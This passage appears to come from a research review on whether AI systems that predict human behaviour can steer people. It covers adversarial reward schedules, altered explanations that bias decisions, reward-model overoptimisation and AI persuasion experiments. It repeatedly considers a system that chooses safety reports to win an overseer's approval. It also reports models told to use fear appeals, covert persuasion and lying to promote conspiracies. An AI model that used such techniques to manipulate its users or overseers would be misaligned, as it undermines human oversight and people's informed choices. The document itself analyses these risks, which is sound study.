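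The results of the dynamic track complicate this conclusion. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry that used no fitted model and beat every other entry in either track. It led people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. The two accounts are consistent if CATIE won only the static track, as seems to have happened.

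The winning dynamic program was called RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". Its designers assumed that people enjoy finding a pattern and dislike losing it. At first, the program rewarded every second choice of the target. The interval then grew to every fifth choice before shrinking again. If someone tried the other option, the pattern stopped and resumed only when they had settled on the target again. The program placed the other option's rewards on trials when the target was also due a reward, or left them until the end.

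*Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, says the idea came from colleagues who kept remarking, while trying out earlier schedules, that they had worked out the logic. It puts the team's best static schedule, also based on intuition, at about 64%, not significantly different from the winner of the static track. The winner scored about 65%, judging by the statistics that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report. A good model may therefore have beaten most intuitive schedules, but it had little advantage over the best of them.

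RaCaS also gives a benchmark for the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues achieved. Their adversary did about as well as the best program that experts designed by hand for almost the same task, and perhaps six percentage points better than a good schedule that was the same for everyone. These comparisons are rough because the studies tested different people, but they suggest that fitting a predictor and searching against it influenced people about as much as skilled designers did, without needing the designers' insight into people.

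The two programs used a similar trick, which relied on people not noticing rewards on an option they weren't choosing. The designers of RaCaS worked this out themselves, while the adversary learned it by trial and error against a network of ten units.

Following the pattern in RaCaS cost most participants only a few cents, but they were trying to maximise their earnings, and the program led them to earn less. They collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have got by choosing at random. Participants who chose each option about equally often earned 28, and the others averaged 24.6.

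### Changing decisions by changing explanations

A schedule of rewards is very different from a safety report. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024), Li and Yin studied a situation closer to the overseer's. Their participants made decisions with the help of an AI model's recommendation and an explanation of it. Li and Yin changed the explanation but not the recommendation.

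In the four tasks, participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic. The explanations scored how much each feature, such as the defendant's age or number of earlier offences, had contributed to the recommendation. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, produce such scores.

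Li and Yin collected 15 decisions from each of 272 people, some of whom saw explanations with randomly hidden or exaggerated scores. They then fitted a small neural network for each task to predict the decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The networks predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, which is modest for a choice between two answers.

The search started from random scores and adjusted them for up to 100 steps in whatever direction raised the network's forecast that the person would make the targeted decision. The scores had to add up in favour of what the AI had recommended, which kept the explanation plausible. Li and Yin needed access only to their predictor of how people would respond, not to the AI that made the recommendation.

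In the hostile version, Li and Yin set discriminatory targets. For example, they searched for explanations that would lead people to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They then compared participants' errors about each group. A false positive here is a wrong prediction that someone will reoffend, so a higher false positive rate for Black defendants means the decisions were less fair to them.

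The altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair than LIME and SHAP did in three of the four tasks. The difference appeared in false positives for income and reoffending and in false negatives for biased texts. In the toxicity task, the difference in false positives fell just short of statistical significance. The effect didn't appear on both measures in any task, so the evidence that it exists is stronger than the evidence that it can be produced reliably. Everyone working on the same case got the same recommendation, so the explanations are the most likely cause of the difference.

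Participants didn't rate the altered explanations as any less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation. A reviewer who could compare two explanations of the same recommendation might notice more, though people who use such systems usually see only one.

Li and Yin also used the same networks to help people, by guiding them towards decisions that combined human judgment with the AI's recommendation. These combined decisions were usually more accurate than either alone. Accuracy improved significantly in three tasks but did not improve in the toxicity task, where people already got more than 80% right.

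Even the helpful version is hard to call honest persuasion, because the search chose the scores for their effect on the reader, and they no longer describe what the AI relied on. If an explanation misrepresents the reasons for a bad recommendation and this leads someone to reject it, the outcome is good, but the person still hasn't received good reasons. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, there may be process harm without outcome harm.

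A predictor can also help people in a more straightforward way. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on data to imitate chess players, then uses it to choose when and how to intervene in their decisions. The system considers how the player is likely to continue instead of assuming perfect play, which can help it avoid advising a beginner to make a move that only a grandmaster could follow up.

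### Can someone forecast who is easy to steer?

A predictor might also help an adversary decide whom to target. In *Attractor Inversion*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues examined this for the two-option and go/no-go tasks. They used networks of four units, even smaller than those in earlier work, so that they could map how a person's preferences change from one trial to the next.

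The maps contain attractors, which are levels of preference that the network tends to settle at if the same thing keeps happening. In the two-option task, the attractor for unrewarded choices was −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 under an adversary, where zero means no preference. If these numbers are log-odds, as the paper's units suggest, they correspond to choosing the option about 44% and 75% of the time. People normally became slightly less likely to choose an option that went unrewarded, but under the adversary they kept choosing it.

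In the go/no-go task, the attractor for no-go shapes also changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32, but the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues added only about two errors per session. The sign change could have such a small effect because an attractor describes where behaviour would end up after many no-go shapes in a row, and people in this task rarely saw even a few together.

People's attractors under ordinary conditions predicted how susceptible they were to steering, with a correlation of −0.60. George and colleagues found that the 36% of participants who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options. They argue that one could therefore identify the people most at risk before any manipulation begins.

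A correlation of this size would help an adversary choose targets, but the adversary would still misjudge many individuals. Part of the correlation may also be an arithmetic artifact. Suppose steering brought everyone to the same final preference. If susceptibility means the change from a person's own starting point, those who started furthest from the target would count as the most susceptible, and a graph of change against starting point would have a slope of −1. George and colleagues report a slope of −0.86. The forecast might therefore identify the people with the most room to change, who aren't necessarily the most gullible. A stronger test would rank new people by predicted susceptibility before exposing them to the adversary.

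George and colleagues want to use their method for defence. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's record of choices and rewards, and look for attractors outside the normal range. The audit would use a predictor of people to detect steering rather than to steer them. The auditor would need the records, which usually belong to the company that controls the rewards.

### How far are these tasks from real oversight?

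The adversaries in these experiments had few options. With two squares, they had only four on each trial, because each square could either give a reward or not. A planner that writes safety reports can choose every word. This gives it more ways to mislead, but also more ways to reach cases where its predictor is unreliable. Dezfouli and colleagues recognised this danger and kept their networks small partly to avoid it. A planner that reached such cases could fail with an overseer, as Bakshi and Bose's robot arm failed with the drawer.

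The data were also unusually well suited to steering. The experimenters had chosen which rewards, repayments or explanations people would see, so the predictors learned what happens when someone deliberately changes these. A company's records of past reports and approvals would be mostly observational data, which are a poorer guide to the effects of a deliberate change.

Repetition also helped the adversary, since a hundred quick choices gave it time to learn a person's habits and to recover when a tactic failed. An overseer may read one report and make one decision, but a system that submits reports every week would gradually get more opportunities.

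The participants had little reason to be suspicious and little at stake. Those choosing between squares earned a cent for each success. They couldn't inspect the reward schedule, ask a colleague, or refuse to decide without more information. An overseer can do all of these things, and knows that whoever wrote a safety report may want it approved.

Predictors have become much broader. The first network was trained on about 48,000 decisions that 484 people made in a single task. The data behind Chiron span 36 areas of behaviour, but Ye and colleagues did not use the model to search for the messages it predicted would work best and then test them on people.

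## Does predicting people better mean controlling them better?

The predictors in these experiments were small or only moderately accurate, but they were still good enough to steer people. A much more accurate predictor could be useless for this if its forecasts hold only for situations that arise in the usual way.

### A charity's mailing records

Suppose a charity has 1,000 people on its mailing list, half of them past donors. Half the past donors and 10% of the others give, regardless of what the charity sends them. Last year the charity sent a personal appeal to 500 people and a standard letter to the other 500. The staff wanted to look after existing supporters, so they sent 80% of the appeals to past donors and 80% of the letters to the others.

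| Message | Past donors | Others | Total gifts | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal appeal | 200 of 400 gave | 10 of 100 gave | 210 | 42% |
| Standard letter | 50 of 100 gave | 40 of 400 gave | 90 | 18% |

A predictor that sees only the message will learn to forecast 42% after an appeal and 18% after a letter. Both forecasts are correct as long as the charity keeps choosing recipients in the same way. But a planner using these forecasts would send everyone the appeal and expect 420 gifts. It would get 300, the same number as if it had sent everyone the letter.

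Statisticians write the observational prediction as P(give | appeal) and the interventional one as P(give | do(appeal)), where "do" means that someone sets the message regardless of who the recipient is. Both are averages over past donors and others, but the weights differ:

P(give | appeal) = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

P(give | do(appeal)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

The observational prediction uses the mix of people who happened to get appeals, and the interventional prediction uses the mix on the whole list. Donor status is a *confounder*, meaning it affects both which message someone receives and whether they give.

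The mistake can also do harm. If the appeal irritated people and lowered everyone's chance of giving by 5 percentage points, the records would show 37% giving after the appeal and 18% after the letter. The planner would still choose the appeal, and the charity would get 250 gifts instead of 300.

A predictor that also uses donor status avoids both mistakes. In the original example, it forecasts 50% for past donors and 10% for the others with either message, so the planner can see that the appeal gains nothing. It is also more accurate, so better prediction comes with better causal knowledge here. But the planner still can't use it to raise more money, because neither message has any effect.

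### Does it help to know more about people?

Seeing donor status was enough because nothing else affected both the message and the gift. In advertising, many things can affect both who sees an ad and how they respond. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) examined 663 Facebook experiments that randomised who could see an ad. They then tried to estimate the ads' effects without the randomised control groups, using flexible machine-learning methods and more than 5,000 facts about each user to compare users who saw an ad with similar users who didn't.

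The estimates were much too high. For early steps such as viewing a page, the median effect in the experiments was a 29% increase, while the better of the two methods gave 83%. For later steps such as a purchase, the figures were 5% and 24%. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook shows ads to people it expects to respond, and it doesn't keep all the information it uses to choose them.

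The estimates were inflated less for campaigns seeking new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, so a planner comparing the two could easily choose the wrong one. If all the estimates were inflated equally, the planner would still pick the best ad.

Accurate forecasts can also mislead a planner about whom to approach. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) studied reminders to renew applications for student financial aid at the City University of New York. In 2017, the reminders raised the share of students who filed on time from 37% to 43%. Athey and colleagues estimate that reminding only the half of students predicted to be least likely to file would achieve less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone, whereas reminding a random half would achieve about half of it.

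The students least likely to file were also hard to persuade. Reminding those most likely to file would have worked much better, but a planner can't learn which group to choose from a forecast of who files without a reminder. The researchers could tell which group responded more to reminders because the university had assigned them at random.

### When search goes beyond the data

Even without confounders, a predictor can fail when a search relies on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a measure can fail once people optimise for it. The charity's mistake is causal, because the planner sets the message without changing what had made it informative.

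In *regressional* Goodhart, the planner picks an output partly because the predictor happens to overrate it. If the true values and the forecast errors are independent and both follow bell curves, the expected true advantage of an output is its forecast advantage multiplied by

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)).

When true values and forecast errors have equal variance, half of the forecast advantage is real, so searching more still helps the planner, though by less than forecast. That can change if very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if large errors are also more common than equally large true values, then among the outputs with the very highest forecasts, a higher forecast can mean a worse output.

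In *extremal* Goodhart, the search reaches cases unlike any in the training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. For example, a predictor trained on ordinary safety reports might forecast a 99% chance of approval for a report that repeats "all tests passed" four hundred times, although any overseer would reject it. A planner that chose this report would be exploiting an error in the predictor rather than a weakness in the overseer.

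Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect for learned models of human preference. They used a large reward model in place of people because human judgments are expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly. As the search continued, the large model's score for the chosen answers rose and then fell.

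For best-of-n sampling, the improvement closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. Its square is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. α reflects the benefit of selection, and β reflects the damage from over-optimisation. The improvement peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β the chosen answers are worse than random ones. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with 60,000.

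Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional data helps. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, trained smaller models on 600 to 300,000 of its judgments, and searched among up to 8,192 answers. The largest improvement achievable with any amount of search grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of judgments. This fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to the data, and it held even when noise reversed a third of the judgments.

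If every judgment is relevant to every request, going from a thousand judgments to a million raises the theoretical ceiling by only about 40%. The theory also suggests that the number of answers compared should grow no faster than the number of judgments, or the search risks exploiting the predictor's errors. Aouad and colleagues have not yet repeated the test with human judges. But Dezfouli's adversary was only somewhat less effective on real people than on the network that simulated them, so a search can keep most of its effect on real people.

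A planner that exploits the predictor's errors fails to steer the overseer, but the overseer still gets a bad report, because nothing about the search made the report sound. The company loses some time if the overseer reads and rejects it. But nobody may notice the bad report if the company has started letting the predictor approve routine reports on the overseer's behalf.

### Accurate models that get the causes wrong

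A predictor can give too little weight to a cause that is in its data. Researchers sometimes test what a model relies on with an ablation, which removes or replaces part of its input. If a model of human choices does almost as well without information about rewards, researchers might conclude that rewards mattered little to the people. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this inference on simulated participants, whose rule for choosing was known exactly.

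In one task, each participant made 200 choices among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. Xie varied how much the choices depended on past rewards and how much on a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. For each setting, Xie trained the predictors on 1,000 participants and tested them on 250 others. The predictors included two neural networks trained from scratch, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on the choices, and a simple learning rule that updates its estimates as Q-learners do.

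Xie then gave each predictor a participant's own past choices together with someone else's rewards. Xie also gave the true rule this mixture, to show how much the forecasts should have changed. The table gives the results for participants whose choices depended only on rewards, apart from some random exploration. The probabilities are geometric means, and an error of zero would mean that a predictor's forecasts changed exactly as the true rule's did.

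| Predictor | Typical probability given to the actual choice | Error in its response to the swapped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| True rule | 70% | 0 |
| Llama | 68% | 0.54 |
| Recurrent network | 66% | 0.50 |
| Transformer network | 63% | 0.59 |
| Simple learning rule | 57% | 0.41 |

Llama predicted choices almost as well as the true rule, but its predictions changed far too little when the rewards were swapped. With the wrong rewards, the typical probability that the true rule assigned to the actual choice fell from 70% to 9%, while Llama's fell only to 56%. The simple rule was the worst predictor in the table, but its response to the swap was the closest to the true rule's.

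The networks could neglect rewards because past choices reflect them. Someone who has picked the third option ten times in a row has probably been winning with it. Even a version of Llama given no information about rewards assigned a typical probability of 62% to the actual choice. A planner that used such a model to decide which rewards to give would probably underestimate their effect on people's choices.

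In a second task, however, Llama beat the simple rule on both prediction and response. Participants searched a grid of 25 squares where neighbouring squares paid similar amounts. Llama had a typical probability of 14% and an error of 0.37, against 11% and 0.49 for the simple rule. It still reacted less than the true rule did.

The swap also created unnatural histories, in which people kept choosing options whose new rewards were poor. In a live experiment, the choices could change along with the rewards. Xie therefore treats the result as a counterexample and not as a finding about people. It shows that a network can predict ordinary sequences of choices accurately without having a correct model of causes. But a network can learn enough about causes to help steer people, as Dezfouli's did.

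### What if the forecasts are right for every possible output?

In each of these cases, the predictor is wrong about something that matters for planning. The charity's predictor is wrong about what would happen if everyone got the appeal, and an over-optimised reward model is wrong about the answers that the search selects. If the predictor made no such errors, the planner would have little to add.

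Let p(d) be the true probability that the overseer approves draft d if the system submits it, and f(d) the forecast. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any draft the system could write. If d* is the draft most likely to win approval and the planner picks the draft d′ with the highest forecast, then

p(d′) ≥ f(d′) − ε ≥ f(d*) − ε ≥ p(d*) − 2ε.

So if every forecast is within 2 percentage points of the truth, the draft the planner chooses will have an approval rate within 4 points of the highest of any draft. The planner still has to find the draft with the highest forecast, which may take a lot of computing, but it needs no further knowledge of the overseer. The guarantee requires forecasts to be accurate for every draft, not just on average.

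An honest use of the predictor may need less. An editor who wants to know which paragraphs the overseer will misread needs good forecasts only for drafts people might ordinarily write. So a predictor could, in principle, help the editor without helping the planner much.

This gap may not last, because experiments can supply the missing knowledge. If the charity randomly chose who got each message, it would soon see that about 30% of people gave whichever message they received. Large companies can run such experiments easily. According to Gordon and colleagues, several leading advertising platforms let advertisers run randomised experiments at no extra cost, and the median experiment in their study covered 7.3 million users. Companies can also learn from other people's experiments. GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiment results were interventional predictions, because the experimenters had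 randomly assigned what each participant saw.

Ordinary forecasts become more useful for steering once an experiment shows how to use them. The best way of choosing students in the financial-aid study started with a forecast of each student's chance of filing without a reminder. It then used the formula

log-odds of filing = α + βt,

where α comes from that forecast, t is 1 for students who get a reminder and 0 for the rest, and the experiment supplies β. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and a fixed change in them matters most for people near the middle. If β were 0.5, a reminder would raise a 5% chance to 8%, a 50% chance to 62% and a 95% chance to 97%. Athey and colleagues estimate that reminding the half of students with the largest gains according to this model would achieve about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. A more flexible method that estimated the gains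 directly from the experiment achieved 68%.

Collecting people's reactions to the planner's own outputs similarly helps with extrapolation, as it did for Bakshi and Bose's robot arm. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each round. Old forecasts may also stop holding as people adapt. For example, an overseer who discovers that a system chooses its reports to win approval might read them more suspiciously.

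### Do robust predictors have to learn causes?

A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024, Google DeepMind) makes the link between prediction and control more precise. It concerns an agent that makes a decision based on what it observes and receives a score, called its utility. The theorem also covers predictors, because choosing a forecast counts as a decision. The agent has to keep making good decisions after interventions on its environment, including random mixtures of interventions, and it is told which interventions were made.

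Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent decides optimally after all such changes, its decisions are almost always enough to work out the causal model of everything that affects its utility, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The exceptions are environments whose probabilities happen to cancel out exactly.

A bet on the charity's mailing shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose the charity sends everyone the appeal, and a forecaster has to name the likelier outcome for a recipient, gift or no gift. With probability q, a sponsor makes the gift on the recipient's behalf. The probability of a gift is therefore q + (1 − q)p, where p is P(give | do(appeal)). A forecaster who correctly takes p to be 30% switches to "gift" when q passes about 29%. One who relies on the 42% in the records switches at about 14%, and so makes the worse bet when q is between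 14% and 29%. An observer can work out p from where the forecaster switches. The proof applies this idea to the whole environment.

Real agents are rarely optimal, but if an agent's utility falls only slightly short of the best possible, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that someone with a nearly correct causal model can find nearly optimal decisions for any goal that depends on the variables in it. A predictor that stayed accurate under every intervention on people would therefore contain what a planner needs to steer them, whatever it was built for.

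But the theorem doesn't apply to a predictor that is accurate only on ordinary data. The charity's message-only predictor forecasts its records correctly but fails as soon as the mailing rule changes. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned correspondingly less about causes. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust predictor. A predictor can't learn to tell a cause from a mere correlation if its training data don't distinguish them.

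The theorem also covers only what affects the agent's utility. If a drafting system's score depends only on whether its report matches the test logs, and the overseer doesn't affect either one, the system can be perfectly robust without knowing anything about the overseer. The theorem is also about the information in a system's decisions, not the system's aims, so even a system that must contain a causal model of people may never use it to plan.

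The original proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, so it doesn't cover agents that steer people. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) later proved a similar result without this assumption.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, address agents that act over many steps. They prove that an agent able to achieve a wide range of such goals must encode how its environment responds to its actions. Suppose an agent can complete any sequence of up to n sub-goals at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent could. Its choices then reveal the probability P that an action has a given result, with an error of at most

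√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a 50% chance, an agent that handles 101 sub-goals with δ = 0.1 must encode the probability to within about 7.5 percentage points. The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and that the environment's rules never change. Neither assumption holds for an overseer.

Richens and colleagues also prove an exception for goals an agent must reach in a single step. It can be optimal for these without encoding the probabilities. This matters for steering because a planner choosing the message with the best immediate effect needs to know which message works best, but not how well any of them works.

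## Can a system influence people without predicting them well?

Several experiments with language models suggest that a system can persuade people well while finding out very little about them. Building systems that predict people badly may therefore not prevent manipulation, even though a predictor that stayed accurate for every message would give a planner most of what it needs to steer people.

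### A game that rewards knowing the other player

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a conversation game about three policy proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal affects three things. In a scenario about AI policy, these are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine facts about these effects, while the other player, the target, doesn't know four of them. The persuader wins if the target chooses A at the end.

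In every game, the target starts by preferring C, would switch to A after learning two particular facts, and would choose B after learning everything. For example, suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust equally. It scores a proposal by adding a point for each of these it thinks the proposal improves and subtracting a point for each it thinks the proposal harms.

| What the target learns | A | B | C | Choice |
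|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development, C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Both of those, and that B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

One fact isn't enough, because A would then only tie with C. Telling the target everything fails too, because B wins. The persuader has to mention two facts and keep quiet about two others, and which ones these are depends on what the target already knows and values. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, sometimes repeating one, wins with probability

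(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both damaging facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both useful ones. The result is highest for six facts, at 7.5%.

The persuader wins this game by hiding the advantages of B, so a win counts as manipulation even if everything the persuader says is true.

The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the *revealed* condition, but had to ask in the *hidden* condition. The target in Experiment 1 was a simple program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. It accepted every fact the persuader gave it, was unaffected by rhetoric and chose the proposal with the highest score. Experiment 2 replaced the program with people who were assigned values to act on, and Experiment 3 with people who followed their own values. The persuaders were either people or o3, a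 reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Target | Condition | o3 won | People won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Against the program with hidden values, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts. Human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and revealed only 2.5 facts. Revealing five facts at random wins about 7% of games, so o3 did no better than if it had ignored the answers to its questions.

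The human results against the program come from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). In that study, OpenAI's older o1-preview won 78% of games in the revealed condition but did not do significantly better than a 10% baseline in the hidden condition. The reported comparisons imply two different success rates for the hidden condition, 10% and 18%. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, while no language model did so in more than 23%.

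Both models are old, so o3's 6% is a poor guide to how well current models would find out what a target wants. o3's success with human targets is more informative, because it shows that a model could persuade people despite this weakness.

### Why were people easier to persuade than the program?

In Experiment 2, o3 asked human targets only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition, yet it won about half the time. Its lead over human persuaders could be due to chance in that condition but was statistically significant in the revealed condition.

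Moore and colleagues also worked out what the program would have chosen given the same facts as the human targets. In the hidden condition, it would have picked the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. The human targets must have been responding to something besides a good selection of facts.

Some of the likely reasons are harmless. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, whereas a person might happily switch to the one the persuader wanted. People may also have volunteered what they cared about, for example by asking which option would do most for the environment.

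The targets almost never chose worse for themselves than the program would have. They made the same choice 61% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time and a better one 19% of the time. But the program was easy to mislead, because it didn't account for what the persuader might be leaving out. Human targets could earn a dollar each time they made the best choice for their assigned values, and their average bonus was nine cents, so they seem to have failed to make the best choice most of the time.

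In Experiment 3, persuaders could also try to change what people valued. o3 apparently tried this in one conversation by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. However, the 94% success rate is based on only 18 games, and the team had to discard more than half of all games because the target's first choice didn't match the values they had reported in a survey. When the analysis included more of those games, o3 still did significantly better than human persuaders in the revealed condition, but its own results no longer differed significantly between the two conditions.

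### Did o3 lack a model of people?

Moore and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing *associative* from *causal* understanding. A persuader with associative understanding has learned which messages and situations tend to go with which responses. One with causal understanding represents beliefs and desires as causes of what people do, and can work out how changing a belief would change a choice. The researchers think people can use both, while o3 relies on associations.

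They acknowledge that the results don't prove this. Perhaps o3 had trouble planning several steps ahead, or keeping track of what each player knew. It may also have been at a disadvantage with a target that never volunteered information, since most of the conversations it learned from were cooperative. The language model that sorted the persuaders' messages into questions and disclosures for the program may have made errors too.

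It is hard to believe that o3 had no useful model of choice, because in the revealed condition, where it knew the target's values, it found the right facts about three times as often as people did. This requires an interventional prediction of how the target will respond to particular facts. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 was good at working out which disclosures would succeed but bad at getting the information it needed from the target. A system like this could become much better at manipulation if someone gave it a file on each person, or if people told it about themselves.

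### More arguments instead of better-aimed ones

A persuader who doesn't know which argument will work on someone can try many. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found evidence that making many arguments helps persuade people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again.

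A conversation with an AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. Ordinary people moved opinions by 5 points, professional canvassers by 7, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8. Debaters who then practised against the AI that had beaten them reached about 10 points.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they changed opinions. This doesn't prove that the claims made the difference, since the AI's messages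 also became slower and shorter.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people who hear more arguments are more likely to hear one they are receptive to. Suppose only one argument in ten would sway a particular person. Twelve arguments chosen at random would include at least one that works 72% of the time, and 37 would do so 98% of the time. A persuader who knew the person well enough to choose the right argument would need only one. A persuader who doesn't know the person can therefore make up for it by using many arguments, as long as the other arguments do no harm. In Moore's game, revealing the wrong facts could lose the game, and revealing many facts didn't help o3 against the program.

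Volume isn't always necessary for persuasion, though. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment on how conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Asking the AI to be brief halved the length of its messages and cut the number of claims by about a third, but did not detectably weaken the effect. Removing its instruction to persuade, while still letting it provide relevant facts and counterarguments, did not detectably weaken the effect either. That version lowered belief by 11.6 points on average. If the facts are true and the counterarguments are sound, the AI is persuading people with good reasons.

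AI can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. When the models could lie, they substantially raised belief as well as lowering it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for arguing against the conspiracy. People who heard arguments for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than people who heard arguments against it did.

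People in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. We therefore can't tell from the size of a persuasive effect whether it came from good reasons or manipulation.

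### Does personal information add to the effect?

Moore's experiments give some direct evidence, since the revealed condition supplied the information about the target that the hidden condition withheld. This information made a very large difference for o3 when the target was the program. When the targets were people, it may have made a large difference if they used their own values, but it made no significant difference if they were assigned values. Human persuaders did not benefit significantly from the information in any of the experiments.

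Studies of personalised messages have also had mixed results. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and others that found messages an AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. They contrast it with a 2025 study by Hackenburg's team that found only small effects, and note that researchers define and carry out personalisation in different ways.

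The newer experiments suggest that a good general approach can work on many kinds of people. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have turned to personal questions when a conversation was already going badly.

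If using personal information to tailor messages helps only a little, it could be because people respond to messages in similar ways, or because predictors can't yet tell who will respond to what. Suppose one message moves half of an audience by 12 points and the other half by 8, while a second message does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves opinions by 10 points on average. Perfect tailoring would raise that to 12, while a predictor that picks the better message for 60% of people would raise it to only 10.4. Better predictors would help a persuader more if people's responses varied more.

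Knowing the audience may matter more for influence than knowing the individual. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies covering public policy, investment and health in Britain, the United States and India. They compared conversations with the model to information cards that favoured one side. The model was most effective on investment and least effective on health. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Some of these differences may come from the tasks or the cards, but a persuader that treated all these audiences alike would probably do worse with some of them.

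### Does hiding the attempt help?

In one version of these studies, Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false promises. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies in the first version contained at least one manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% in the second.

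The extra manipulation didn't make the model significantly more effective on public policy, but it did help strengthen people's existing views about investments and reverse their views about health supplements. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's views and behaviour, while disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in their beliefs. These are only correlations, and the model may have used some techniques mainly on people who were already resisting. But they suggest that a manipulator can't rely on using as many tricks as possible and would benefit from knowing which ones work.

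Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence beyond a single conversation. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

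Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The covert chatbot used each person's existing view to choose which side to argue, but this personal information helped little. The covert chatbot also had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open conversation was devoted to it, so the experiment doesn't show that secrecy itself weakens an argument. A covert conversation of the same length and focus would be a better comparison.

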